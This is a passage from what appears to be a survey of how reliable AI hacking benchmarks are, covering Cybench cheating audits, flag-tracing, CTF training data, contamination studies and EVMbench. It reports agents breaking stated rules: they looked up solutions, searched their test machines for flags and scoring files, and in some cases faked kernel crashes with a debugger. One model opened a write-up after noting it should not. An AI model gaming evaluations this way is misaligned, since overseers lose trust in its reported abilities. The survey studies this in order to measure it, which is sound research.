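| Severe warning | 185 of 506 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The clean rate is Dreadnode's version of the verified solve rate. The row for the standard warning has fewer runs because Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20, which usually stopped without doing anything.

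With no rule, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no tasks. Some models' scores were much less reliable than others'. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two cleanly, while GPT-5.5 passed 19, 15 of them cleanly.

The standard warning reduced the number of passes obtained by cheating from 78 to 30, and the severe warning reduced it to 11. Eight models still got at least one pass by cheating under the severe warning, and the methods changed. The number of runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which the agent searched its own test machine for the flag or the scoring files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the machine this way began to do so. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, noted in its reasoning that it should not read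 the write-up, and kept working. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the write-up and used the solution.

### How much lookup added to the scores

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the pass rate and the clean rate to cheating. This overstates how much cheating raised the scores, because it assumes that a model would have failed every task on which it cheated. For example, with no rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks but only eight cleanly, which makes it look weaker than several cheaper models. Under the standard warning, it passed 20, all cleanly, so it had been looking up answers to puzzles that it could solve. Some passes counted as cheating may also have been honest solves by an agent that had searched for a write-up and found nothing.

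A better estimate compares the 210 passes with no rule to the 174 clean passes under the severe warning, for the same models and tasks. The difference of 36 passes is 17% of the 210 and less than half the 78 passes that involved cheating.

Nearly all of this difference comes from five tasks that no model solved cleanly when there was no rule. Models passed these tasks 40 times with no rule, but only nine times cleanly under the severe warning. On the other 18 tasks, the corresponding totals were 170 and 165. Agents also looked up answers to easier tasks, but mostly to ones they could solve anyway. This pattern matches the (1 − p) term in the formula from the first section.

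The clearest case is Robust CBC, the cryptography puzzle that had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. Models passed it six times across the three prompts, and every pass involved cheating. Models passed another cryptography puzzle, Failproof, twelve times, with no clean solves.

These comparisons use one run per model, task and prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so the totals are more reliable than the figures for any one model. The severe warning may also have discouraged legitimate work. Opus 4.8 fell from 20 clean solves under the standard warning to 14 under the severe one, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. If the warning did discourage legitimate work, lookup added even less than 17%.

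Opus 4.8's saturation of Cybench therefore looks mostly real, at least as far as lookup is concerned. No model cleanly solved Robust CBC or Failproof under any prompt, but Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the other 21 tasks under the standard warning. Opus 4.6, whose score led Anthropic to call Cybench saturated, cleanly solved 17 of 23 under the severe warning. That is some way below 100%, but it had only one attempt at each task, while Anthropic gave it 30.

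### Tracing each flag to its source

Dreadnode's method searches for forbidden behaviour. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026) describes a system, CTF-ABACUS, that instead looks for evidence that the agent carried out an attack. It puts the agent's commands and their results in order, then finds the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. It counts the solve as genuine if the attack came first and the flag came from the target.

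They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from Hack The Box. The models ran in D-CIPHER, one of the two harnesses in *CTFusion*, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two language models from different developers judged the records separately. Security researchers then judged 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the system's verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of its verdicts that the agent had shown no attack.

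The agents recovered 1,056 flags across the four benchmarks. CTF-ABACUS could trace 72.9% of them to an attack, and the share ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on another benchmark. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning without running an attack, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, compared with 31.0% on Cybench alone.

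Agents rarely looked up solutions on the web. Of the 171 unsupported flags, agents came across 151 in the test environment, such as by reading a file, without showing that they could carry out the attack. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source. On Robust CBC, for example, all six models recovered the flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was exposed. Cybench's original scoring rule can inflate scores in such cases, because it gives credit as soon as the flag appears in the agent's output, whether or not the agent submits it.

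An exposed flag is partly the test designer's fault, and the researchers concede that on trivial challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. They also tried to detect unsupported flags by the type of command that produced them, but their detector marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those that came from an attack, so it was almost useless. The same command can be part of a legitimate analysis in one run and find the flag by luck in another, and a reviewer can tell the difference only from the steps before it.

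Counting only flags that came from an attack lowered every model's overall score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. On Cybench, the ranking of the six models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.88 between the original and verified rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. On the Hack The Box set, the correlation was −0.06, so the original ranking did not predict the verified one. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only six models, but the pass rate on some benchmarks could mislead a buyer choosing between models.

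### Why the cheating rates differ so much

Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit of Cybench, published by Stein, Brown and colleagues in April 2026, which found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. The published rates range from 0.3% to 37.1%, partly because the audits divide by different totals.

| Audit | Successful runs with cheating | Share of successful runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
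| CAISI | 4 | – | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 16 of 464 | 3.4% | – |
| Dreadnode, no rule | 78 of 210 | 37.1% | 15.4% |

CAISI calculated its rate as a share of all runs, including the many failures, while the other two audits counted only successful runs. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's rate falls from 37.1% to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's. Dreadnode's original 37.1% is 11 times the rate found by Stein and colleagues, who used the same denominator.

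Kouremetis and colleagues also point out that they counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. This matters less than it seems, because failed runs count only toward their 33.0% figure for cheating attempts. Their 37.1% figure covers only passes, but it can include passes in which the forbidden search didn't help, whereas CAISI counted a run only if the agent solved the task using an answer it found.

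Tools probably explain more of the difference. Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine, while CAISI's agents and those in the CTF-ABACUS study, which ran D-CIPHER in its default form, had to fetch pages with general-purpose commands. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of 23 tasks in Dreadnode's test with no rule. In the CTF-ABACUS study, six models, including Opus 4.8, got a combined total of only eight flags from outside sources. Some of this contrast comes from the definitions, because CTF-ABACUS doesn't count searches that find nothing. But *CTFusion* also found a large effect from adding web search to D-CIPHER, although its prompt told the agent to use the search tool.

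In 2024, a search tool had made almost no difference to Cybench scores, so the models must have changed as well. Similarly, CAISI found successful lookups by only two models, both among the newest in its records. Among the 2026 models, however, Kouremetis and colleagues found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. At about the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A rate near zero on a test with open internet access would therefore now be surprising.

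### Why CTF-ABACUS recovered so few Cybench flags

In the CTF-ABACUS study, the median model recovered 36% of the Cybench flags, including those found through shortcuts. This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's near-perfect scores, especially since one of the six models tested, Opus 4.8, is newer than the model that scored close to 100%.

The figure is a median, and most of the six models are weaker than Anthropic's best. Dreadnode also tested five of them and a close predecessor of the sixth. With web search and no rule against cheating, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, while the other four passed eight to twelve. The median across all six was 52%. A typical leading model was therefore far from saturating Cybench in one attempt per task, even when it could search the web for the answers.

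The budget probably accounts for much of the rest. An attempt that reached $3 counted as a failure. Dreadnode's runs used an average of 3.7 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for), which $3 would cover only at an average price of about 81 cents per million. The same limit was enough for the median model to recover 87% of the flags in the Hack The Box set, but agents did more work on Cybench, trying a median of nine different techniques per run compared with 5.5. The researchers read this as thrashing, but it could equally mean that the tasks need more steps and the money ran out before the agents finished. Because the researchers used a single budget throughout, their results can't separate the two explanations.

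Some tasks may also have been broken. In one Cybench run, Opus 4.8 could reach the public internet but not the machine it was supposed to attack. It found the organisers' write-up and took the flag from that. An agent that did not find the write-up would have scored zero on the same task, and neither result would measure hacking ability. If many targets were unreachable, this would help explain why Cybench's recovery rate and share of genuine solves were so low.

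### Remembered flags and remembered methods

The CTF-ABACUS study also gives the most direct evidence so far on whether models have memorised the flags. If they had memorised many of them, many runs would end with the model simply stating the flag. Human reviewers examined all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. They judged the model to have worked out the answer in 115 cases and recalled it from training in nine. The other three were a leak, a lucky guess and a case they couldn't decide.

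Nine out of 1,056 is less than 1%. The reviewers could have mistaken some remembered flags for derived ones, since a model can present a memory as reasoning, but even if all 115 derivations were memories, the total would be only 12%. Recall does not happen often enough to explain high scores on these benchmarks, though it does occur. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was meant to analyse, described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

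None of the audits could detect methods remembered from training. A model trained on a write-up can carry out the attack it describes and get the flag from the target. CTF-ABACUS would count this as a genuine solve, and Dreadnode would count it as clean. CTF-ABACUS might even accept a method that the agent looked up during the test. In one of Dreadnode's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on a web challenge without success, then read a write-up, adapted the trick it described and solved the task. Dreadnode counted this as cheating, but it could pass CTF-ABACUS's check because the attack was real and came before the flag.

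Results on the hardest tasks hint that models have memorised only some of the published methods. Robust CBC and Failproof both come from SekaiCTF 2022, so their solutions had been public for more than three years when Dreadnode ran its test. In 130 attempts at the two puzzles, no model solved either without cheating. In another run, Opus 4.8 identified a reverse-engineering task as a GlacierCTF 2023 challenge and then searched for the write-up, which it would hardly have needed if it had memorised the solution. Models may have memorised more of the solutions to easier challenges, because more competitors solve and write about them, and a short trick is easier to memorise than a long cryptographic attack.

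Cybench can't settle the question because its newest tasks date from March 2024, leaving no unseen tasks for testing the latest models. Zhang and colleagues had planned to keep adding tasks, but CAISI was still using 40, the original number, in late 2025.

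## Models trained on competition archives

The Cybench audits could not show whether a model had learned an attack from a write-up. Some researchers now train models on write-ups deliberately, because old competitions provide thousands of hacking problems with known solutions. One team, mostly at Amazon, has described two ways to do this in detail, and both produced large gains on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench.

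Training on competition archives differs from contamination because the model can improve without having seen any of the test tasks. In the formula from the first section, training on similar tasks raises p, the success rate on unseen tasks, at least for CTFs. Even a live competition can't show whether the model has become better at hacking in general or only at CTFs, since the new challenges are CTFs too.

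### CTF-Dojo: practising on rebuilt challenges

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, took 658 challenges from a teaching archive that Arizona State University maintains. The challenges came from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. Many need a server and particular old software to run, and setting one up by hand can take an experienced person an hour. The team had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write the configuration files instead. Of the 658 challenges, 650 started and responded correctly in all three separate builds.

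Two "teacher" models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges in a revised version of the EnIGMA harness, with up to 40 turns per attempt. They failed often, so the team collected 8,361 write-ups, matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges, deleted the flags and added a matching write-up to the prompt. The team instructed the model to use the write-up's ideas without referring to it. When the team tried this on six models, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217.

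The team also changed port numbers, file locations and, where possible, flags between attempts, so that a model could not rely on the details of one copy. Over four attempts per challenge, these changes raised the number Qwen3-Coder solved from 169 to 211.

The teachers produced 1,006 successful runs on 274 challenges. The team removed duplicates and kept at most two runs per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, which left 486 runs. It deleted the write-ups from these runs and checked a fifth of them for traces of the hints. It then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to imitate the runs.

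Deleting a write-up from the record of an agent's run doesn't undo its influence on the run. The agent may appear to choose the right approach early when it had read which approach worked. A model that imitates such runs could learn to try the published technique that usually fits a given kind of puzzle. This habit is useful in CTFs, which nearly always have an intended solution, but it may help less against ordinary software.

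### Cyber-Zero: practising on an imaginary computer

Organisers often shut down their servers after a competition, and many challenges can't be rebuilt. An earlier project, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), therefore used only the write-ups. It discarded any shorter than 1,000 characters or without an identifiable flag, leaving 6,188 write-ups that covered 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions.

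One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the competitor, with access to the challenge description and the list of files but not the write-up. A second copy played the computer's terminal. It had the write-up and the flag, and it made up plausible output for each command without running any challenge program. If the competitor stopped making progress, the terminal model could include a short hint in its output, and the team found that few runs succeeded without these hints. The team also instructed the competitor to make mistakes on purpose, so that the runs would show how to recover from them.

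The team generated three runs per write-up. It kept those that ended with the right flag, followed the harness's format and matched the write-up, as judged by another language model. After it dropped the longest runs, 9,464 remained, about half of those generated. These checks cannot establish that a real machine would have behaved as the terminal model predicted, so some runs may train models to use commands that do not work.

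### How much the scores rose

The table shows the largest of the three models, Qwen3-32B. The benchmarks have fewer tasks than usual because the team left out 17 that it could not get to work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 60.0% or 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
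| All three | 323 | 20.3% or 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Some entries in the "before" column have two values because the papers report different baselines for the same model. CTF-Dojo's headline gain of 11.6 percentage points is measured from the lower baseline. The gain is 9.9 points from the higher baseline, which Zhuo and colleagues use when they discuss the effect of more data. Cyber-Zero's gain of 11.4 points is also measured from the higher baseline. The smaller models gained 4.7 and 7.1 points from CTF-Dojo.

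The overall figures count every task equally, so they depend heavily on InterCode-CTF, whose challenges come from picoCTF, a platform for high-school students. At least half of CTF-Dojo's extra solves were on InterCode-CTF. On Cybench, the rise from 5.0% to 17.5% is an increase from two solved tasks to seven.

The CTF-Dojo model nevertheless scored higher overall than either of its teachers, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5%. It had learned only from their successful attempts, some of which depended on write-ups. On the harder Cybench challenges, however, DeepSeek-V3, one of the teachers, solved 11 tasks and the CTF-Dojo model solved seven.

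### Keeping the test tasks out

For Cyber-Zero, the team excluded every write-up from competitions used in any of the three benchmarks. For CTF-Dojo, it removed only three challenges, by hand, because they were also test tasks. It kept other challenges from the same competitions, including picoCTF, SekaiCTF, HKCERT and CSAW, the source of NYU CTF Bench.

Removing three challenges probably still left test tasks in the training data. CTF-Dojo's published list has nine challenges from CSAW 2017 and two from CSAW 2021 with the same names as tasks that Shao and colleagues list in NYU CTF Bench. The teacher models solved six of these 11. The list has 274 solved challenges in total, the same number that supplied training runs, so the student model appears to have trained on solutions to six of its own test tasks. The match is based on names and competitions, so the files could differ, but it is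 unlikely that they differ for all six.

The overlap has a limited effect on the headline result. After training, the 32B model solved 20 of the NYU CTF Bench tasks, 11 more than before. If all six overlapping tasks are among those 11, they account for more than half of the gain on that benchmark, but only 1.9 points of the 11.6-point overall gain.

The other shared competitions matter less than they seem to, because only successful runs went into CTF-Dojo's training and neither teacher solved any picoCTF or SekaiCTF challenges. None of the runs came from Hack The Box or GlacierCTF either. These four competitions supply all of InterCode-CTF and all but two of Cybench's 40 tasks. CSAW is the exception, with 30 of the 274 challenges. Cyber-Zero had no CSAW write-ups, and its 32B model gained 17 tasks on NYU CTF Bench, more than CTF-Dojo's did. However, Cyber-Zero's model also trained on 19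 times as many runs.

Excluding a competition from the training data doesn't exclude its techniques. According to Shao and colleagues' descriptions, three cryptography tasks in NYU CTF Bench depend on the same weakness in the same encryption method, and other competitions include many puzzles about it. The training and test challenges also share a format, and some of the same people may have written both.

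Neither project could control what was in Qwen3's original training data. If that data included write-ups of the test tasks, the further training may have made the model better at using what it had already memorized. Part of the gain would then come from that earlier exposure, though it would look like new skill.

### A general skill or a habit of solving CTFs

Zhuo and colleagues argue that Cyber-Zero teaches "fundamental cybersecurity reasoning patterns" and that their models have not memorised particular solutions. The exclusion of whole competitions supports the claim about memorisation fairly well. If the claim about reasoning is also right, the models have gained real skill from old challenges, as human competitors do.

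The effect of adding data offers some support for the first claim. The 14B model scored 60.4% on InterCode-CTF before this training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them. If the model only needed to get used to the format, a few hundred challenges should have been enough. However, the full set had both more runs and more varied challenges, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

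Other results suggest that a good part of the gain comes from learning to work in the test harness. Both projects trained the models on runs in the format of the EnIGMA harness and tested them in a version of it. The team also tried SWE-agent-LM, a family of models that other researchers had trained for software engineering. The 7B version solved nothing on any of the three benchmarks, mainly because it couldn't follow the instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, it solved 46.2% of InterCode-CTF. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size had solved 34.1% with no hacking practice, so most of the 46-point gain probably came from learning to work in the harness at all.

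The 32B version of SWE-agent-LM averaged 12.7% on the three benchmarks, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. Heavy training on one kind of agent task seems to have made SWE-agent-LM worse at another, even though both involve reading code and running commands. Training on CTFs could likewise reduce performance on real software, but neither project tested this.

This matters when the scores are used to compare models. Cyber-Zero's small 32B model, which was trained on thousands of simulated CTFs, and Google's general-purpose commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both averaged 33.4%, and their results on each of the three benchmarks were within about a point of each other. The matching scores are weak evidence that the two models would be equally good at attacking an unfamiliar company network, because only Cyber-Zero's model had this extra training for the test.

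### Results that would tell the two apart

The most useful experiment would test the CTF-trained model and the original model on a different kind of task, such as reproducing real vulnerabilities in CyberGym or crossing a simulated corporate network, in a harness that neither has practised in. A third model, trained on the same number of non-hacking runs in the EnIGMA harness, would show how much of the gain comes from learning the harness. If the CTF-trained model beat both of the others by a wide margin on the new tasks, that would be strong evidence that it had learned a general skill. If its advantage disappeared, its CTF score would be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar targets.

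Neither paper reports such a comparison. Zhuo and colleagues list CyberGym and other benchmarks of real vulnerabilities among existing environments, but tested CTF-Dojo's models only on CTFs.

The survey by He and colleagues covers several other trained systems, but none of its entries shows whether skills learned from CTFs transfer to other hacking tasks. Pentest-R1 learned from CTFs by reinforcement learning. The survey credits it with better multi-step penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but lists CTFs as its test environment. CIPHER learned from 300 Hack The Box write-ups and was also tested on CTFs. A third system, xOffense, scored 72.72% on AutoPenBench, a set of 22 synthetic tasks and 11 real CVEs. AutoPenBench is closer to the kind of test needed, but xOffense trained on penetration-testing data, so its score doesn't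 measure transfer from CTFs.

He and colleagues conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. They also find that systems designed for one area of attack rarely show gains outside it. Both findings make the narrower reading more plausible, though neither comes from testing one model before and after CTF training.

### A claim of four weeks

David Slater co-founded Armadin, a company that uses AI to test its clients' defences. He told Axios that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated" and "useless" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

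This is a company's account of its own product. Constantin gives no scores and does not name the benchmarks, explain what counted as beating one, or say whether the team trained a model or only improved its harness. The word "every" is the hardest part to accept because it would have to include CyberGym, for which He and colleagues reported a best result of 17.9% in the 2025 paper that introduced it.

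A weaker version of the claim is easy to believe. A skilled team with a strong model could probably raise its score on most CTF benchmarks a great deal in a month. The campus event that Tang and colleagues studied showed that a better harness alone can quadruple a score, and CTF-Dojo achieved its gains with only 486 training runs. CTF-Dojo's 32B model still failed 33 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, one of the harder benchmarks, but Armadin presumably started with a much stronger model.

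## Vulnerabilities from before and after the training cutoff

Researchers have compared models' success on vulnerabilities from before and after the training cutoff, both in the Linux kernel and in CyberGym's open-source programs. Others have made a similar comparison for cryptography challenges. In all three comparisons, models did not do clearly better on the tasks that could have been in their training data. However, the samples were small or the groups were unequal, so exposure could still be raising the scores a good deal.

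### Reproducing Linux kernel bugs

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) tested models on 100 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. All 100 came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits. Write-ups and exploit code for many of these vulnerabilities become public after a grace period, so a model could have learned from them in training.

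Pu and colleagues gave the agent the patch that fixed the vulnerability, the programmer's message explaining it, the kernel's source code, and a virtual machine running the last version before the fix. The agent could search the code, run programs in the virtual machine and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger. It had ten hours, without internet access, to write a proof of concept that crashed the kernel.

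The scoring script accepted any kernel crash, even one not caused by the intended fault, so the researchers read the records of all the stronger model's successes to confirm the cause of each crash. They also found four cases in which an agent had faked a crash by using the debugger to tamper with the running kernel, and counted these as failures.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the stronger model, reproduced 56 of the 100 vulnerabilities at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.1 Codex reproduced 47 at a medium setting. Both have a stated training cutoff of 30 September 2024. Pu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities by whether the programmer submitted the patch before or after that date. The table's 95% intervals are a standard approximation calculated from the counts.

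| Model | Patched before the cutoff | Patched after | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 6.2 points | −13 to 26 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 3.0 points | −17 to 23 |

Both models did slightly better on the older vulnerabilities, but gaps of this size would arise by chance more than half the time. Pu and colleagues concluded that success was "not sensitive" to the cutoff.

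They also checked whether one group was harder than the other. Race conditions, faults that appear only when two operations overlap in time, were much harder for the agents. Codex Max reproduced 29% of them, compared with 64% of the other vulnerabilities. Race conditions made up 24% of each group. Out-of-bounds errors, an easier type, made up 15.5% of the older group and 17.5% of the newer one.

These checks did not cover the programmers' messages, which also affect how often the models succeed. When the researchers removed the messages, Codex Max fell from 56 successes to 39 and Codex from 47 to 36. If newer patches had more informative messages, that difference could have hidden a benefit from exposure. The distortion is probably small, because 79 of the 100 messages acknowledged a bug without explaining how to trigger it.

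A model that had memorised a proof of concept might also be expected to get it right on the first try. Codex Max did this on six vulnerabilities and Codex on ten, and three in each group were from after the cutoff. If memory played no part, the expected number would be about two or three for Codex Max and about four for Codex. These first-try successes therefore show no sign of memorisation, although there are very few of them.

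### How large an effect the kernel study could miss

By a common convention, a study is large enough if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. With success rates near 50%, the smallest gap that the kernel study could detect this reliably is about

2.8 × √(0.25/58 + 0.25/42) = 0.28

or 28 percentage points. The square root is the standard error of the gap. The factor 2.8 combines the 1.96 standard errors needed for a significant result with another 0.84 to make that result likely.

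Under the formula from the first section, a 28-point increase over a true rate of 52.4% would mean that exposure turned about 60% of failures into successes. A much smaller effect would be easy to miss. In *CTFusion*, turning about 9% of failures into successes would be enough to explain the whole gap between old and live challenges. The same proportion would raise Codex Max's score by about four points, and detecting that increase reliably would take more than 2,000 vulnerabilities on each side of the training cutoff. KernelCTF had released 116 when Pu and colleagues collected their data.

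A second run of Codex Max, with the same model and tasks, also shows how much the results vary. It reproduced 52 vulnerabilities, four fewer than the first run, because it failed on 11 that the first run had reproduced and succeeded on seven that the first run had missed. A six-point gap between two different groups of vulnerabilities is therefore not surprising.

The sorting may also have made any effect look smaller. A vulnerability patched in August 2024 counts as old, but its write-up may not have appeared until after the cutoff. Every agent also received the patch, so a model gained nothing from remembering it, and the comparison can only detect help from memorised write-ups, exploits and discussions. Exposure could help more on a benchmark that withholds the patch.

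Codex Max reproduced 22 of the 42 newer vulnerabilities (52%), which suggests a success rate somewhere between 37% and 67% on similar vulnerabilities it has not seen. If the stated cutoff is correct, memorised exploits cannot explain this result. The 52% rate is therefore a better guide to the risk from newly published patches than the overall rate of 56%.

Pu and colleagues later compared their agent with SyzDirect, an automated tool that searches for crashing inputs without a language model. SyzDirect doesn't run on newer kernels, so they used the older vulnerabilities from its own evaluation, relying on their finding that the cutoff seemed not to matter. Codex Max reproduced 57 of 85 (67%), compared with 42 of 100 for SyzDirect. The researchers say Codex Max did better there than on KernelCTF because the older bugs were probably easier, since an automated tool had already triggered all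 of them. That is plausible, but the cutoff comparison could easily have missed a difference as large as the rise from 56% to 67%, so exposure may have contributed too.

### Cryptography challenges with and without official solutions

In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination using the availability of solutions instead of dates. Their benchmark includes 150 cryptography CTF challenges, 137 of them from 2023 or later. Competition organisers had published official solutions to 85 of the 150, and the other 65 had no official solution online. The researchers tested 17 models, with three attempts at each challenge.

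If the models had memorised official solutions, they should have done better on the 85 challenges that had them than on the 65 that didn't. Instead, all 17 models solved a smaller share of the 85. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, solved 40 of the 85 (47%) and 44 of the 65 (68%). The average model solved 27% of the challenges with official solutions and 42% of those without. Wang, Liu and colleagues concluded that contamination had not meaningfully inflated the scores.

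Publishing a solution should not make a challenge harder for a model, so the 15-point gap more likely means that the two groups differed in some other way. Organisers may make more effort to publish solutions to difficult challenges, or the competitions that publish official solutions may be harder in general. Chance may also have contributed, since the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors if each challenge counts once.

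A difference in difficulty could easily hide a benefit from exposure. Suppose exposure turned 9% of failures into successes, as in the *CTFusion* example. An observed score of 27% would then correspond to a true rate of 20%, and exposure would account for about a quarter of the successes. The AICrypto figures are compatible with an effect of this size and also with no effect.

Human results could help separate difficulty from exposure. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected competition scoreboards for 100 of the challenges and found that the top ten entrants solved an average of 81%. If those entrants had done about 15 points worse on the challenges that later received official solutions, as the models did, difficulty would explain the models' results. If the entrants had done 25 points worse, the models' results on those challenges would be better than expected, which would be a sign of exposure.

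Whether a challenge has an official solution is also a poor measure of whether a model has read a solution to it. Competitors may have posted write-ups of the other 65 challenges, and some official solutions may have appeared after a model's cutoff. Either would make the groups more alike. Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote solutions for the challenges that lacked them and published the full set, which will make the comparison harder to repeat with future models.

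### CyberGym's newer tasks

CyberGym has far more tasks than either of these benchmarks. Of its 1,507 vulnerabilities, 1,368 come from an existing collection that ends on 31 July 2024. Wang, Shi and colleagues added 139 more recent ones, up to 21 April 2025, partly to compare results by date. They report "no strong effect of data contamination".

The word "strong" matters because the newer group is still small. For a model with a cutoff at the end of July 2024 and a score of about 18%, close to the paper's best result without extended reasoning, comparing the two groups would reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. Exposure could therefore add several points, a large part of such a low score, without being noticed. If a model solved 5% of the older tasks and 2.5% of the newer ones, the difference might look like chance.

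The findings of CyberGym and the kernel study support each other to some extent. Both involve real vulnerabilities in large programs, where the agent has to build an input that works. Together they make it unlikely that memorised answers explain most of the models' success on such tasks, but memorisation could still have a smaller effect.

### The dispute over EVMbench

The argument about EVMbench started from evidence that models had already been exposed to its vulnerabilities. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released the benchmark in February 2026. It tests whether agents can find, fix or exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. A vulnerability in one can let an attacker take the money immediately. The benchmark contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 code repositories that independent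 auditors had examined in contests on a platform called Code4rena. The best agent found 45.6% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 72.2% of a smaller selection.

OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, objected that leading models had probably seen the audit reports in training. It also called at least four of the listed vulnerabilities invalid.

The second objection has a limited effect on the overall score. If exactly four of the 120 vulnerabilities are invalid and all count equally, removing them would change the best detection score from 45.6% to between 44% and 47%. The invalid entries could be more useful as a test for memorization. An agent that reports one may be repeating a mistake from the published audit, although it could also have made the same mistake independently.

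Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, agree that exposure is likely. They found that about 36 of the 40 repositories came from contests that ended before August 2025, well before most of the tested models were released. EVMbench's agents have no internet access, so they could not look up the reports during the test, but the models could have learned from those reports in training.

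Neither argument measures how much exposure raised the scores. A model may have read a report without remembering it, or may remember it but be able to find the vulnerability without it. In one of EVMbench's experiments, hints from humans raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%, turning about 88% of its failures into successes. This gives a rough idea of the largest effect to expect, since a perfectly remembered audit report might help about as much as the hints did, and a vague memory would presumably help much less.

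EVMbench has too few recent tasks for a date split of its own to settle the question. Only about four of its repositories are from August 2025 or later, and at an average of three vulnerabilities per repository, they would provide about a dozen tasks.

Peng, Wu and Zhou therefore collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts from after mid-February 2026. They chose attacks that came after the release of every model they tested, which is safer than using training cutoffs because a model can't have trained on events after its release. They tested eight agents on finding the vulnerabilities and five on exploiting them.

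| Best result | EVMbench tasks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the vulnerability | 47.5% | 65% |
| Exploiting it | 72.2% (original EVMbench result) | 0 of 110 attempts |

The best detection score was higher on the new attacks than on the old ones, but it should have been lower if memorised reports had greatly inflated the scores. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from 37.5%, the second-best score on the old tasks, to 30.0%, the worst on the new ones. Some models may have benefited more from exposure than others, but a single ranking based on 22 attacks is weak evidence for this.

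The two sets of tasks also differ in ways unrelated to exposure. Each new attack involved a single serious flaw that a real attacker had already exploited, while an audited repository usually had several flaws, some of which nobody may ever have exploited. All or nearly all the agents found the vulnerability in six of the 22 new cases, mostly because it was a well-known type.

Despite its size, the drop in exploitation from 72.2% to zero is probably not much stronger evidence of contamination. An audit report describes where a vulnerability is and what causes it, so remembering the report should help at least as much with detection as with exploitation, and the best detection score did not fall. The new exploitation test was also stricter. Agents had to work out the state of a copy of the real blockchain, obtain the tokens needed for the attack and make a net profit, all without hints. The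 result is better evidence against EVMbench's claim that finding vulnerabilities is the main obstacle for agents, which is mainly how Peng, Wu and Zhou use it.

They also found that rankings changed with the harness. In five of six comparisons, an open-source harness did better than the one supplied by the model's developer, by up to five points. EVMbench had mostly tested each model only in its developer's harness. If exposure changed scores by five points or less, the effect would be hard to detect by comparing tests that used different harnesses.

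Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI sells the models that might replace human auditors, while OpenZeppelin sells audits and Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company. That is a reason to check the counts and test conditions closely, which anyone can do because Peng, Wu and Zhou published their data and scripts.

### Renewing SCONE-bench with later attacks

Smart-contract attacks happen often enough that a benchmark can replace its tasks as models' training cutoffs move forward. Anthropic did this with SCONE-bench, which it had developed in 2025 with its own Fellows programme and MATS, a research training programme. An agent receives a smart contract, looks for a vulnerability and tries to steal the contract's money in a simulation. The score is the total dollar value of what it steals, at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

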